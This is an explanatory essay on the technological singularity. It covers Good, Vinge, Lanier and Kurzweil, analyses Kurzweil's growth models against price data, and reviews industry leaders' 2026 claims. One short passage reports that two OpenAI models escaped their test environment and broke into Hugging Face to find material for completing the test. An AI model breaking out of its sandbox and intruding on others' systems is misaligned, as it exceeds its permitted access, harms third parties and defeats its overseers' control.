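# The technological singularity: philosophical critiques and the case for accelerating progress

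## What "singularity" means and what the dispute is about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when machine intelligence makes technology change so quickly that nobody beforehand can reliably predict what human life will be like after it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a theory stops giving answers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied it to machine intelligence in a widely read 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

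Kurzweil's case rests on long records of falling prices for computing power and an explanation of why they should keep falling. Some critics dispute the facts. They expect the trends to flatten, or doubt that faster chips bring better software. Others think the argument is conceptually confused. They say it treats history as a story with a fixed ending, or that information means nothing without someone to interpret it. New measurements can settle the dispute about trends without answering these philosophical objections. The word "singularity" is also ambiguous, since people may use it to mean a curve, a cause, a limit on knowledge or a period of history.

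### Four senses of one word

In the literal, mathematical sense, the function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and is undefined at zero. A technological singularity in this sense would be a date on which machine intelligence began to improve infinitely fast. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten found little support for this idea. For the rate of improvement to become infinite, the time machine intelligence takes to double would have to shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theory that predicts this.

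In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

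Good's argument doesn't specify how long each generation of machines takes to design the next or how much better the next one is, so it doesn't justify his word "unquestionably". If each improvement takes more effort than the last, machines could keep designing better machines for a long time without anything resembling an explosion.

In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily for decades. He thought this might happen through AI, through links between people and computers so close that the users counted as superhuman, or through biologists finding ways to improve the human brain directly. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. According to the note that introduces the essay on Kurzweil's website, the change is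 a singularity in the sense that no current model of reality is enough to predict what lies beyond it.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated how strong this limit on prediction is on an email list, with Vinge taking part. Hal Finney began with the analogy that makes the claim attractive, that a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. The analogy is weaker than it looks because people, unlike insects, have theories and can reason with some success about things that outperform them. Vinge's claim is also in tension with his own forecast that the human era will end, since that is a prediction about what happens after the singularity. A milder version avoids both objections: forecasts that take human-level minds for granted stop being trustworthy once there are minds of another kind.

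Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is permanently transformed. He expects enormous growth but says it will be finite at every date. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light reaches an observer outside. People today find it hard to see past the singularity, just as the observer finds it hard to see past the horizon, though nothing infinite happens at either boundary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the point at which people and computers essentially merge.

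Critics who conflate these senses can end up refuting a claim nobody made. The objection that nothing in nature becomes infinite rules out a literal singularity, but it doesn't affect Kurzweil's argument, which never needed infinity, or Good's, since his machines could stop improving at some finite level far above the human one. If AI turns out to be poor at AI research, that would count against Good's explosion, but Vinge could still point to biology and to human–computer links. If economists learn to forecast a world full of superhuman machines quite well, Vinge would be wrong about foresight, but Good might still be entirely right about the machines. Evidence that computing is about to stop getting cheaper would weaken Kurzweil's case most, because his dates depend on that trend.

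Defenders can exploit the same looseness. Showing that computers are still improving exponentially supports one premise of Kurzweil's forecast but establishes nothing about an intelligence explosion.

### Three ways of growing

Much of the later argument depends on the shapes of curves, so those shapes need exact definitions. In each formula below, x(t) is the size of some quantity after t years and x₀ is its starting size.

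Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Here r is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718…. The doubling time never changes. On the Princeton CITP blog, Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and so doubles about every 70 years. Computers have followed the same kind of curve, but much faster. By Moore's law, a rule of thumb, their speed and capacity double every 18 months, which is about 60% growth a year. Felten counts some 33 doublings over fifty years, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

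Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with the size of the quantity:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T)

At t = T the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity, so this curve has a literal singularity at a definite date.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−kt)), where A = (K − x₀)/x₀

The constant k sets the pace. The table shows one example of each curve. All three start at 1 and initially grow by 1% a year. The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at year 100 (T = 100), and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 4 (K = 4, k = 1/75).

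| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.22 |
| 200 | 7.39 | no value | 3.31 |
| 400 | 54.6 | no value | 3.94 |

For the first twenty years the three columns stay within about 3% of one another, so modest measurement errors would hide the difference. By year 99 the hyperbolic quantity is about forty times the size of the other two. Its doubling time halves with each doubling, from 50 years to 25 to 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. When the logistic column diverges from the exponential one depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 4,000 instead of 4, the logistic curve would stay within 4% of the exponential for five hundred years, and during that time nobody could infer the ceiling from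 the figures alone.

Felten thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the Princeton CITP post, pointing out that the human population's growth rate rose over a very long time from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano accepted that growth rates cannot rise forever. He thought the interesting question was whether the economy still has room to grow by 10% or even 100% a year, since most people would call that a singularity whatever happened afterwards. This seems the right way to interpret the mathematics. A hyperbolic curve can describe the past well and stop fitting long before the date when it would reach infinity, but the growth before it stops fitting might still transform society.

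An exponential curve also has no special point. From anywhere on it, the past looks flat and the future looks steep, and a change of scale makes any stretch look like any other. The apparent bend in a plotted exponential comes from the choice of axes. So if technology really grows exponentially, the curve alone cannot show when a singularity begins. Something else has to mark the beginning, such as the moment when machines match people or when people can no longer keep up.

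### Lanier and Kurzweil

The exchange that set the terms of the dispute took place on Edge, a website on which scientists and writers answer one another's essays. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who pioneered virtual reality, began it in November 2000. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked an outlook that he found all around him in the computer world and called "cybernetic totalism". Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, he admired. His complaint was against people who take its great metaphor for the only one. He broke the outlook down into six beliefs, which in plain words are these:

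1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter because it is a mere side effect.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is the single best description of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
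6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that living things and matter become as easy to rewrite as software. This will happen very soon, perhaps around 2020, and being human afterwards will be impossible or unrecognisably different.

The claims about reality, persons and experience are philosophical. No measurement would settle whether a person is "no more than" a pattern, because people who disagree about that can agree on every measurement. The claim about Moore's law is empirical, and so is the forecast of a merger, which includes a date. The claim about Darwin is partly philosophical and partly empirical. Whether evolution is the *best* description of culture depends partly on what one wants from a description, but Lanier also offered evidence on the question. He said that a decade of attempts to breed software by Darwinian methods had produced nothing that made software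 in general any better.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the last events of history, and wrote that the other five must come before it. The forecast does need something like the claim about Moore's law, since enormous quantities of computation would not remake biology without a gain in quality. But the philosophical beliefs seem dispensable. Kurzweil, for example, holds that experience is the most important thing in the universe and still expects machines to transform the planet by 2045. A person could also hold the philosophical beliefs without accepting the forecast. Lanier himself wondered whether Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett, whom he regarded as the sharpest exponents of the underlying worldview, believed in the coming upheaval. He argued that forecasters had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash, and he asked readers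 to judge this argument separately from his views on the first five beliefs.

Lanier and Kurzweil later spoke one after the other at a technology event in Atlanta, and Lanier added a postscript. In it he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted to find, a question that still applies to every graph in this debate.

Kurzweil (2001) replied the following July in *One Half of an Argument*. He counted himself among the "cybernetic totalists" but declined the label. He sided with Lanier on experience, writing that no instrument can detect consciousness without built-in philosophical assumptions and agreeing that consciousness is the most important question about what exists. To the charge that he had stacked the deck, he answered that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and that when one technology levels off another takes over.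 He thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", in which people are so absorbed in current difficulties that they cannot see where their field is going. He also complained that Lanier had ignored his main proposal for the software of intelligence, which was to learn it from the human brain.

Lanier and the totalists disagreed less about the pace of change than the tone suggests, since he too expected technology to bring huge and sudden changes in the near future. He disagreed with them about who would be responsible, insisting that whatever happens will be the doing of particular people. The upheaval in his list had not happened when 2020 ended. This counts against the belief as Lanier summarised it, but not against Kurzweil's own dates of 2029 and 2045.

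### The announcements of 2026

A quarter of a century after the exchange on Edge, the heads of leading AI companies began to apply the word to the present. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, was the first to do so in 2026. In the first weeks of the year he declared, "We have entered the Singularity", and called 2026 the year of the singularity. Electrek (2026) reported these remarks alongside a series of his earlier AI forecasts that had failed. In a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January, Musk explained that he meant a point of no return, like an event horizon. About three weeks later he responded to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with a more modest post, quoted in Fortune (2026): "Just the very early stages of the singularity". By July he was again saying that we are in it.

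Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, also ended Google's developer keynote on 19 May with the word "singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, quoted him as saying that we are at its foothills. In the longer quotation that Reece (2026) posted the next day, Hassabis is more careful. He guesses that people will one day look back and realise they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity".

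Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast Relentless on 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He added that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, at the lunch table. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped the test environment during a test of their abilities and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete it.

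The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. This is a fair criticism of Altman. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, says that humanity is already past the event horizon and describes what that is like, but doesn't say what would count as being past it. The essay also calls technological progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential looks that way at every date, including dates long before computers, so this can't be a reason to think that the singularity has begun now.

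According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Kurzweil's singularity involves an unmistakable break, unlike Altman's gradual version. But Kurzweil's curve is also smooth, so the two men are close on the mathematics. The change would look like a break only to people who cannot keep up with it.

Marcus's objection fits Musk less well, since "point of no return" is a definition of sorts, though nobody could easily check whether it applies. Kurzweil used the event horizon to make a point about what people can see, while Musk uses it to make one about whether they can turn back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, uses it to suggest that people might pass into a singularity and find that everything seems the same as before, just as someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing.

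Marcus was mistaken about Hassabis. Within hours of the keynote, Hassabis told Albergotti that he understands "singularity" to mean an era. In a conversation at Stanford that week, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he described that era as the period around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year. He thought AGI would bring "a new human era". This is essentially Kurzweil's sense of the word, with different dates.

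Marcus then tried several definitions himself and found that none had come true. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. In his view, the break-in at Hugging Face proved little because a person at OpenAI had started the test without the usual safeguards. If it means people merging with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil once told TIME, it is clearly some way off. To test Good's sense of the term, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI would be able to do, and counted no more than two that current systems could manage.

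That count dates from the summer of 2026, when the field was changing quickly. In early August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Such results still fall far short of the "last invention". Good required a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and his explosion depends on machines that design their own successors. Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

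Marcus acknowledged that "foothills" was the safer claim. Hassabis's version is also the easiest of the three to check, provided that people can agree on what counts as AGI, because it includes a year. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks are one attempt to settle what counts.

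## The argument from past trends: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates, unlike the announcements of 2026, come out of an explicit argument, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave it equations and a graph of 49 calculating machines. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his best-known book, gave the fullest list of its premises. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

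1. An evolutionary process feeds its products back into itself. Each stage supplies better tools for making the next, so the process speeds up.
2. Technology continues biological evolution, because people use one generation of tools to design the next.
3. Information technologies therefore improve exponentially, as measured by what a fixed sum of money buys.
4. Every particular technique eventually runs out. As it does, commercial pressure and research money bring a replacement.
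5. The trend therefore outlives any single technique, and forecasters can extend it for decades.

Kurzweil uses DNA to support the claim about feedback. Once life could record its designs, evolution could build on earlier experiments, and major changes took tens of millions of years instead of billions. Computers are a more recent example. Engineers drew the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and now they use computers to work out much of the next design.

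Kurzweil thinks most people miss the consequences of accelerating progress because they expect it to continue at today's speed. His favourite example is the human genome project. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many of them scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would have taken 10,000 years, but if the yearly output doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth year.

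Even a critic who rejects the comparison with evolution has to explain why computing has become so cheap. The evolutionary premises are supposed to give a reason to expect this trend to continue. But feedback alone is a weak reason, since tools can help people make better tools even if each improvement helps less than the last. Whether growth is exponential depends on the strength of the feedback, which Kurzweil describes with a small mathematical model.

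### The model and its assumptions

Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, because better computers are better design tools:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows. Replacing V with c₁W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so, starting from V₀,

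V(t) = V₀ · e^(kt), where k = c₁c₂

The exponential growth depends on the exact proportionality. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, a computer four times as powerful would produce new knowledge only twice as fast. W would then grow roughly with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. If instead computing power rose with the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic and would reach infinity on a definite date.

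Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But a stronger link between knowledge and power would give him the literal infinity that he rejects. Feedback alone therefore doesn't imply exponential growth. Kurzweil gets it by choosing the one intermediate case that produces it, and only the historical record can show whether he chose correctly.

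He also needs something stronger than a plain exponential. On a graph where a straight line would mean exponential growth, his 49 machines curved upward. By his reckoning, the computing speed that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. To explain this he adds spending on computation, N, which he takes to grow exponentially at its own rate g, and he makes new knowledge proportional to all the computing that people pay for:

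N = N₀ · e^(gt)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is

V(t) = V₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], where k is now c₁c₂N₀

This is a double exponential. The growth rate at time t is k · e^(gt), so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The simplified formula that Kurzweil prints reduces to t² in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. His equations do give the double exponential he wanted.)

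The growth rate rises in the model only because spending rises, and the model doesn't explain why spending should rise. It also makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending, which Kurzweil's own figures contradict. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of revenue a year. If the growth rate were proportional to spending, it should have risen at least thousands of times over. Instead it tripled, as the doubling time fell from three years to one. Extra spending must therefore have had steeply diminishing returns, which the model leaves out.

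### Where the 20,000 years come from

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The only input is his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the rate it has reached by its end, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240:

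10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same way of counting reproduces two of his other figures. It gives about 20 years of progress to the 20th century and 100 years of progress to the first 25 years of the 21st (20 + 40 + half of 80). Crediting each decade with its final rate overstates the total for the 21st century. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800 years, but that would still be startling, so the correction hardly matters.

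The claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade is much harder to defend. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* converts it to growth of about 7% a year and extrapolates backwards, which implies as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. Kurzweil has a partial answer, because he thinks the doubling time used to be longer. But his estimate that the whole 20th century amounted to 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate requires a doubling in every decade of that century. On that assumption, the 1990s alone would have produced as much progress as the previous ninety years, which brought powered flight, antibiotics, nuclear energy and the computer.

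It is also unclear what to count. Kurzweil speaks of the rate of "paradigm shifts" (fundamental changes of method) and of increasing "order" (which he defines as how well information fits a purpose). Nobody has a scale for either, and his evidence is mostly lists of historical milestones. His argument is much stronger for computing power per dollar, which does have a unit.

### Five techniques, one curve

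Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, but Kurzweil treats it as the latest stage of a longer trend in which five successive techniques, or paradigms, have sustained the growth of computing. The dates below come from a separate source, the economist Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), and show when each kind of machine appears in his data.

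| Technique | Kurzweil's example | Dates in Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines for the 1890 US census | 1902–1950 |
| Relays (electrically operated switches) | Robinson, a wartime British codebreaking machine | 1939–1944 |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election | 1942–1961 |
| Separate transistors | Machines for the first space launches | 1956–1979 |
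| Integrated circuits | The personal computer | 1971 onwards (microprocessors) |

Each technique improves along an S-curve, which levels off as engineers exhaust the technique's potential. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, Kurzweil notes, transistors already had a market in portable radios. He thinks this is typical: investors see a limit coming and fund alternatives, and the successor is usually in use in some niche before the old technique stalls. In this way, innovation turns a series of S-curves into one continuing exponential.

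The joined curve is exponential only under fairly strict conditions, though. If a new technique arrives every twenty years and each raises the ceiling a thousandfold, long-run growth is about 41% a year. If new techniques arrive less often, or each new ceiling is a smaller multiple of the last, the joined curve flattens too, even though a replacement always turns up. Pressure and money explain why people search for a successor, but they don't guarantee that one exists or that it will improve on the old technique by as much as before.

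Kurzweil conceded much of this when the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his graphs. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, like his chart of milestones, can't be used to predict the future. He argued that an exponential trend on a linear time axis can be extended, but only after checking that techniques to support it are available and will not saturate. On this account, extrapolating from the law requires an engineering forecast each time.

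In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that flat chips would reach their limit by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and that a sixth technique, building circuits in three dimensions, would follow. He thought carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, were promising, and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain.

One computing technology has replaced another only four times, and two of those replacements came within a few years of each other around the Second World War. That is a small sample for a law. Nordhaus also found that the enormous gains of the three decades before 2006 all came from refining one basic technology, stored-program computers with microprocessors descended from an Intel chip of 1971. A technology with enough room for improvement can evidently sustain the trend for a long time, but this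 also means that some of the fastest growth on record did not test Kurzweil's claim about replacements.

### Why only information?

Cars and aircraft have not doubled in speed or halved in price every year, so the law needs some restriction. In January 2001, Kurzweil wrote that it applied to all of technology but was easiest to measure where information was involved. In his reply to Lanier that July, he narrowed the claim, saying that specifically the processing and movement of information grow exponentially.

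Kurzweil told Lanier that transport is at the top of an S-curve because communication has taken over many of its purposes. Colleagues in different cities can meet by video, so there is little pressure to develop faster transport. Lanier had blamed "lock-in", the tendency of an existing system of roads, vehicles and habits to resist change. Kurzweil pointed out that the internet also depends on a huge infrastructure, yet keeps expanding.

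The substitution is real, but it explains only some of the stagnation. Nobody can send cement or groceries by video link, and people who must move them would gladly pay for a method that halved in cost every year. Kurzweil's other argument for treating computing as special was a reply to Lanier, who had mentioned that dinosaurs did not keep growing forever. Kurzweil answered that greater size may or may not help an animal, while better price-performance always helps a technology. But it would help railways too, so this argument doesn't distinguish computing from transport either.

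Physical size is a better explanation. Kurzweil estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, which fits about 31 times as many components onto the same area. Engineers can keep shrinking the object that represents a piece of information, but a vehicle must still have room for its passengers. If this is the right explanation, the exponential growth depends more on a physical peculiarity of information than on a general tendency of evolution, and whether it continues depends on how much further engineers can shrink, stack or otherwise rearrange the parts.

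### The price record

Nordhaus's study is the best independent test of the long series, because he built his own series from 253 devices. He measured computing power relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds with pencil and paper. Because computers took on new tasks over the decades, he spliced together different measures of performance, from addition speed to modern software tests. To check whether the splicing had distorted the result, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. By that direct measure, the PC was about 470 billion times as powerful as the person, compared with 410 billion times on Nordhaus's index.

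Over the whole period from 1850 to 2006, Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. He knew of no other good or service with a record like it. But the timing doesn't fit Kurzweil's account so well. Before the Second World War productivity in computing rose by only about 3% a year, close to the average for the economy. Around 1945 the trend broke sharply, and since then growth has averaged 45% a year. (Nordhaus uses continuously compounded rates, so in ordinary terms this is about 57%.)

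Kurzweil's double exponential can be checked against these findings, because he published the curve he fitted to his machines. In a simpler notation it is

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The table compares the doubling times this curve implies at the middle of each period with measured ones. The measurements up to 2006 come from Nordhaus, and the later ones, which are for AI chips, come from the research group Epoch AI.

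| Period | Measured doubling time (years) | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | about 23 | 3.0 (in 1925) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Kurzweil is right that the cost of computing has fallen rapidly and roughly exponentially for eighty years. But in the measured column, growth jumps in the 1940s and then stays fast while speeding up and slowing down, with no consistent trend towards the shorter doubling times that steady acceleration would produce. Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the early decades. Kurzweil's doubling every three years gives 13 doublings between 1910 and 1950, about a ten-thousandfold gain, while Nordhaus's rates give about five, a gain of perhaps thirtyfold. Nordhaus warns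 that figures from before 1945 are rough, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size wouldn't explain the difference.

Defenders of the theory could point out that the break of the 1940s was a change of technique, which the theory predicts. But if one such change multiplies the growth rate by fifteen, the theory no longer describes smooth acceleration.

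In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took account of cloud computing and new types of chip. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But the rate is the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar that its P100 did in 2016, or 49% more each year. The November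 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* keeps the figure.

These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower. The prices include Nvidia's large profit margins, so they reflect competition as well as engineering. But these errors would have to be large for the data to fit the double exponential, which predicts that performance per dollar should by now more than double every year.

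In the same data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. In Kurzweil's model, a sixteenfold rise in spending would produce a sixteenfold rise in the growth rate, and nothing like that has happened. This is weaker evidence than the long record, because AI chips are only part of all computing and research money takes years to yield better chips, but it points the same way. The money has bought quantity. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the computing power a dollar buys.

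*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collects current and historical prices for running AI models on standard tests. For frontier models, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, far faster than any hardware trend Kurzweil plotted. Cheaper chips can account for only a small part of this decline, so most of it must come from better models, more efficient ways of running them, or thinner profit margins. These prices strongly support Kurzweil's broad claim that capability per dollar grows exponentially, but they make his claim that falling hardware prices are the best guide to that growth look weaker.

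### The dated predictions

Kurzweil converts his hardware trend into dates by estimating the brain's computing speed. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He counts the human race as ten billion such brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. Putting these numbers into his fitted curve reproduces the four hardware dates in his 2001 essay to within a year.

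Kurzweil argues that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because on a steep exponential even a hundredfold mistake shifts a date by only a few years. The shift is about six years on his curve, but would be nearly twelve if growth were 49% a year. The assumed growth rate matters much more for the distant dates. Going from the computing power of one human brain for $1,000 to that of the whole human race for the same price takes 26 years on his curve and 58 years at 49%.

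The year 2045 has a similar origin. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it as an extrapolation of hardware trends combined with a guess about how much computation would greatly disrupt society. Kurzweil projects that in the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy roughly the computing capacity of the human race. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, each year's new machines will have a billion times that capacity, which is the threshold Kurzweil chose for the singularity.

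The table lists his main dated predictions from the 2001 essay, the 2005 book and an essay of about 2001 in the anniversary selection.

| Date | Prediction | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Supercomputers match the computing capacity of a human brain | 2001, 2005 |
| About 2011 | Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | about 2001 |
| By 2019 | Moore's law ends | 2001 |
| About 2020 | Personal computers match the capacity of a brain | 2001, 2005 |
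| About 2023 | $1,000 buys the capacity of a brain | 2001 |
| Mid-2020s | Effective software models of human intelligence exist | 2005 |
| 2020s | Nanotechnology can make almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2005 |
| By the end of 2029 | Computers pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation | 2005 |
| By 2030 | Robots the size of blood cells can scan a brain from inside | 2001 |
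| About 2037 | One cent buys the capacity of a brain | 2001 |
| 2045 | The singularity | 2005 |
| About 2049 | $1,000 buys the capacity of the human race | 2001 |
| About 2059 | One cent buys the capacity of the human race | 2001 |
| By 2100 | Nonbiological intelligence is trillions of trillions of times as powerful as human intelligence | 2001, 2005 |

Kurzweil also forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he estimated that researchers would take about twenty years to work out how the several hundred regions of the brain operate.

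*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the dates 2029 and 2045 and still used the price-performance of computing as its main evidence, with the series extended to 2023. Kurzweil made the law itself more modest, presenting it mainly as a feedback loop in information technologies and putting less weight on a general law of evolution. Neural networks trained on huge amounts of data took over much of the role that brain scanning had played in the 2005 book.

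Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has become more demanding, at least in its wording. In 2005 the requirement was to pass the Turing test, which is based on conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of Kurzweil, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He may see the two as equivalent, since he has long treated passing the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence. Anyone checking the prediction will need to know which version he means.

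## Purpose and direction: the charge that the singularity is a story with a fixed end

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes with more than price data. His books also place the computer in a history that runs from the Big Bang to a universe full of intelligence, and many critics object to this history far more than to his graphs. They say he has written a story and chosen the ending in advance. The complaint is hard to assess as it stands, because it combines four claims that can be true or false independently of one another:

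- Direction: over history, some quantity such as complexity or computing power tends to rise.
- Cause: something makes it rise, so the rise isn't an accident or a statistical illusion.
- Goal: it rises for the sake of some end. (Philosophers call this kind of explanation teleology.)
- Inevitability: the end will come whatever people do.

A process can have a direction without having a purpose or a fixed end. A car left in the rain gets rustier because of chemistry, not in order to achieve anything, and its owner can stop the rust with paint. Having a purpose doesn't guarantee the outcome either, since a medical student has a goal and may still fail. An outcome can also be practically inevitable without anyone intending it, as with the sun eventually swelling and scorching the Earth.

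### Kurzweil's universe and Teilhard's

In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) explained the acceleration of progress by feedback alone. His explanation claims that progress has a direction and a cause but, like compound interest, it doesn't need a goal.

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that evolution creates patterns of increasing order, and that these patterns are the ultimate story of the world. He divides the story into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before. In *Theologies of Information*, the writer and artist Wiley (2017) compares these epochs with the stages of cosmic history proposed by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard finished *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but the Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, and it came out only in 1955, after his death.

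| Kurzweil's epochs | Teilhard's stages |
|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | The Earth forms |
| Biology | Life |
| Brains | Brains |
| Technology | Humankind |
| Human intelligence merges with technology | The "noosphere", a web of thought around the Earth |
| The universe wakes up | Cosmic consciousness, the "Omega Point" |

Wiley thinks the match is suspiciously close. He finds it telling that Kurzweil never mentions Teilhard in six hundred pages, and concludes that the forecast comes from a theological idea rather than from an estimate of what is likely. But the first four rows are weak evidence of borrowing. Anyone who arranges natural history by complexity will put physics before life, life before brains, and people near the end. Only the agreement in the last two rows is surprising, and even if Kurzweil did take those stages from Teilhard, that wouldn't settle whether the forecast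 is true.

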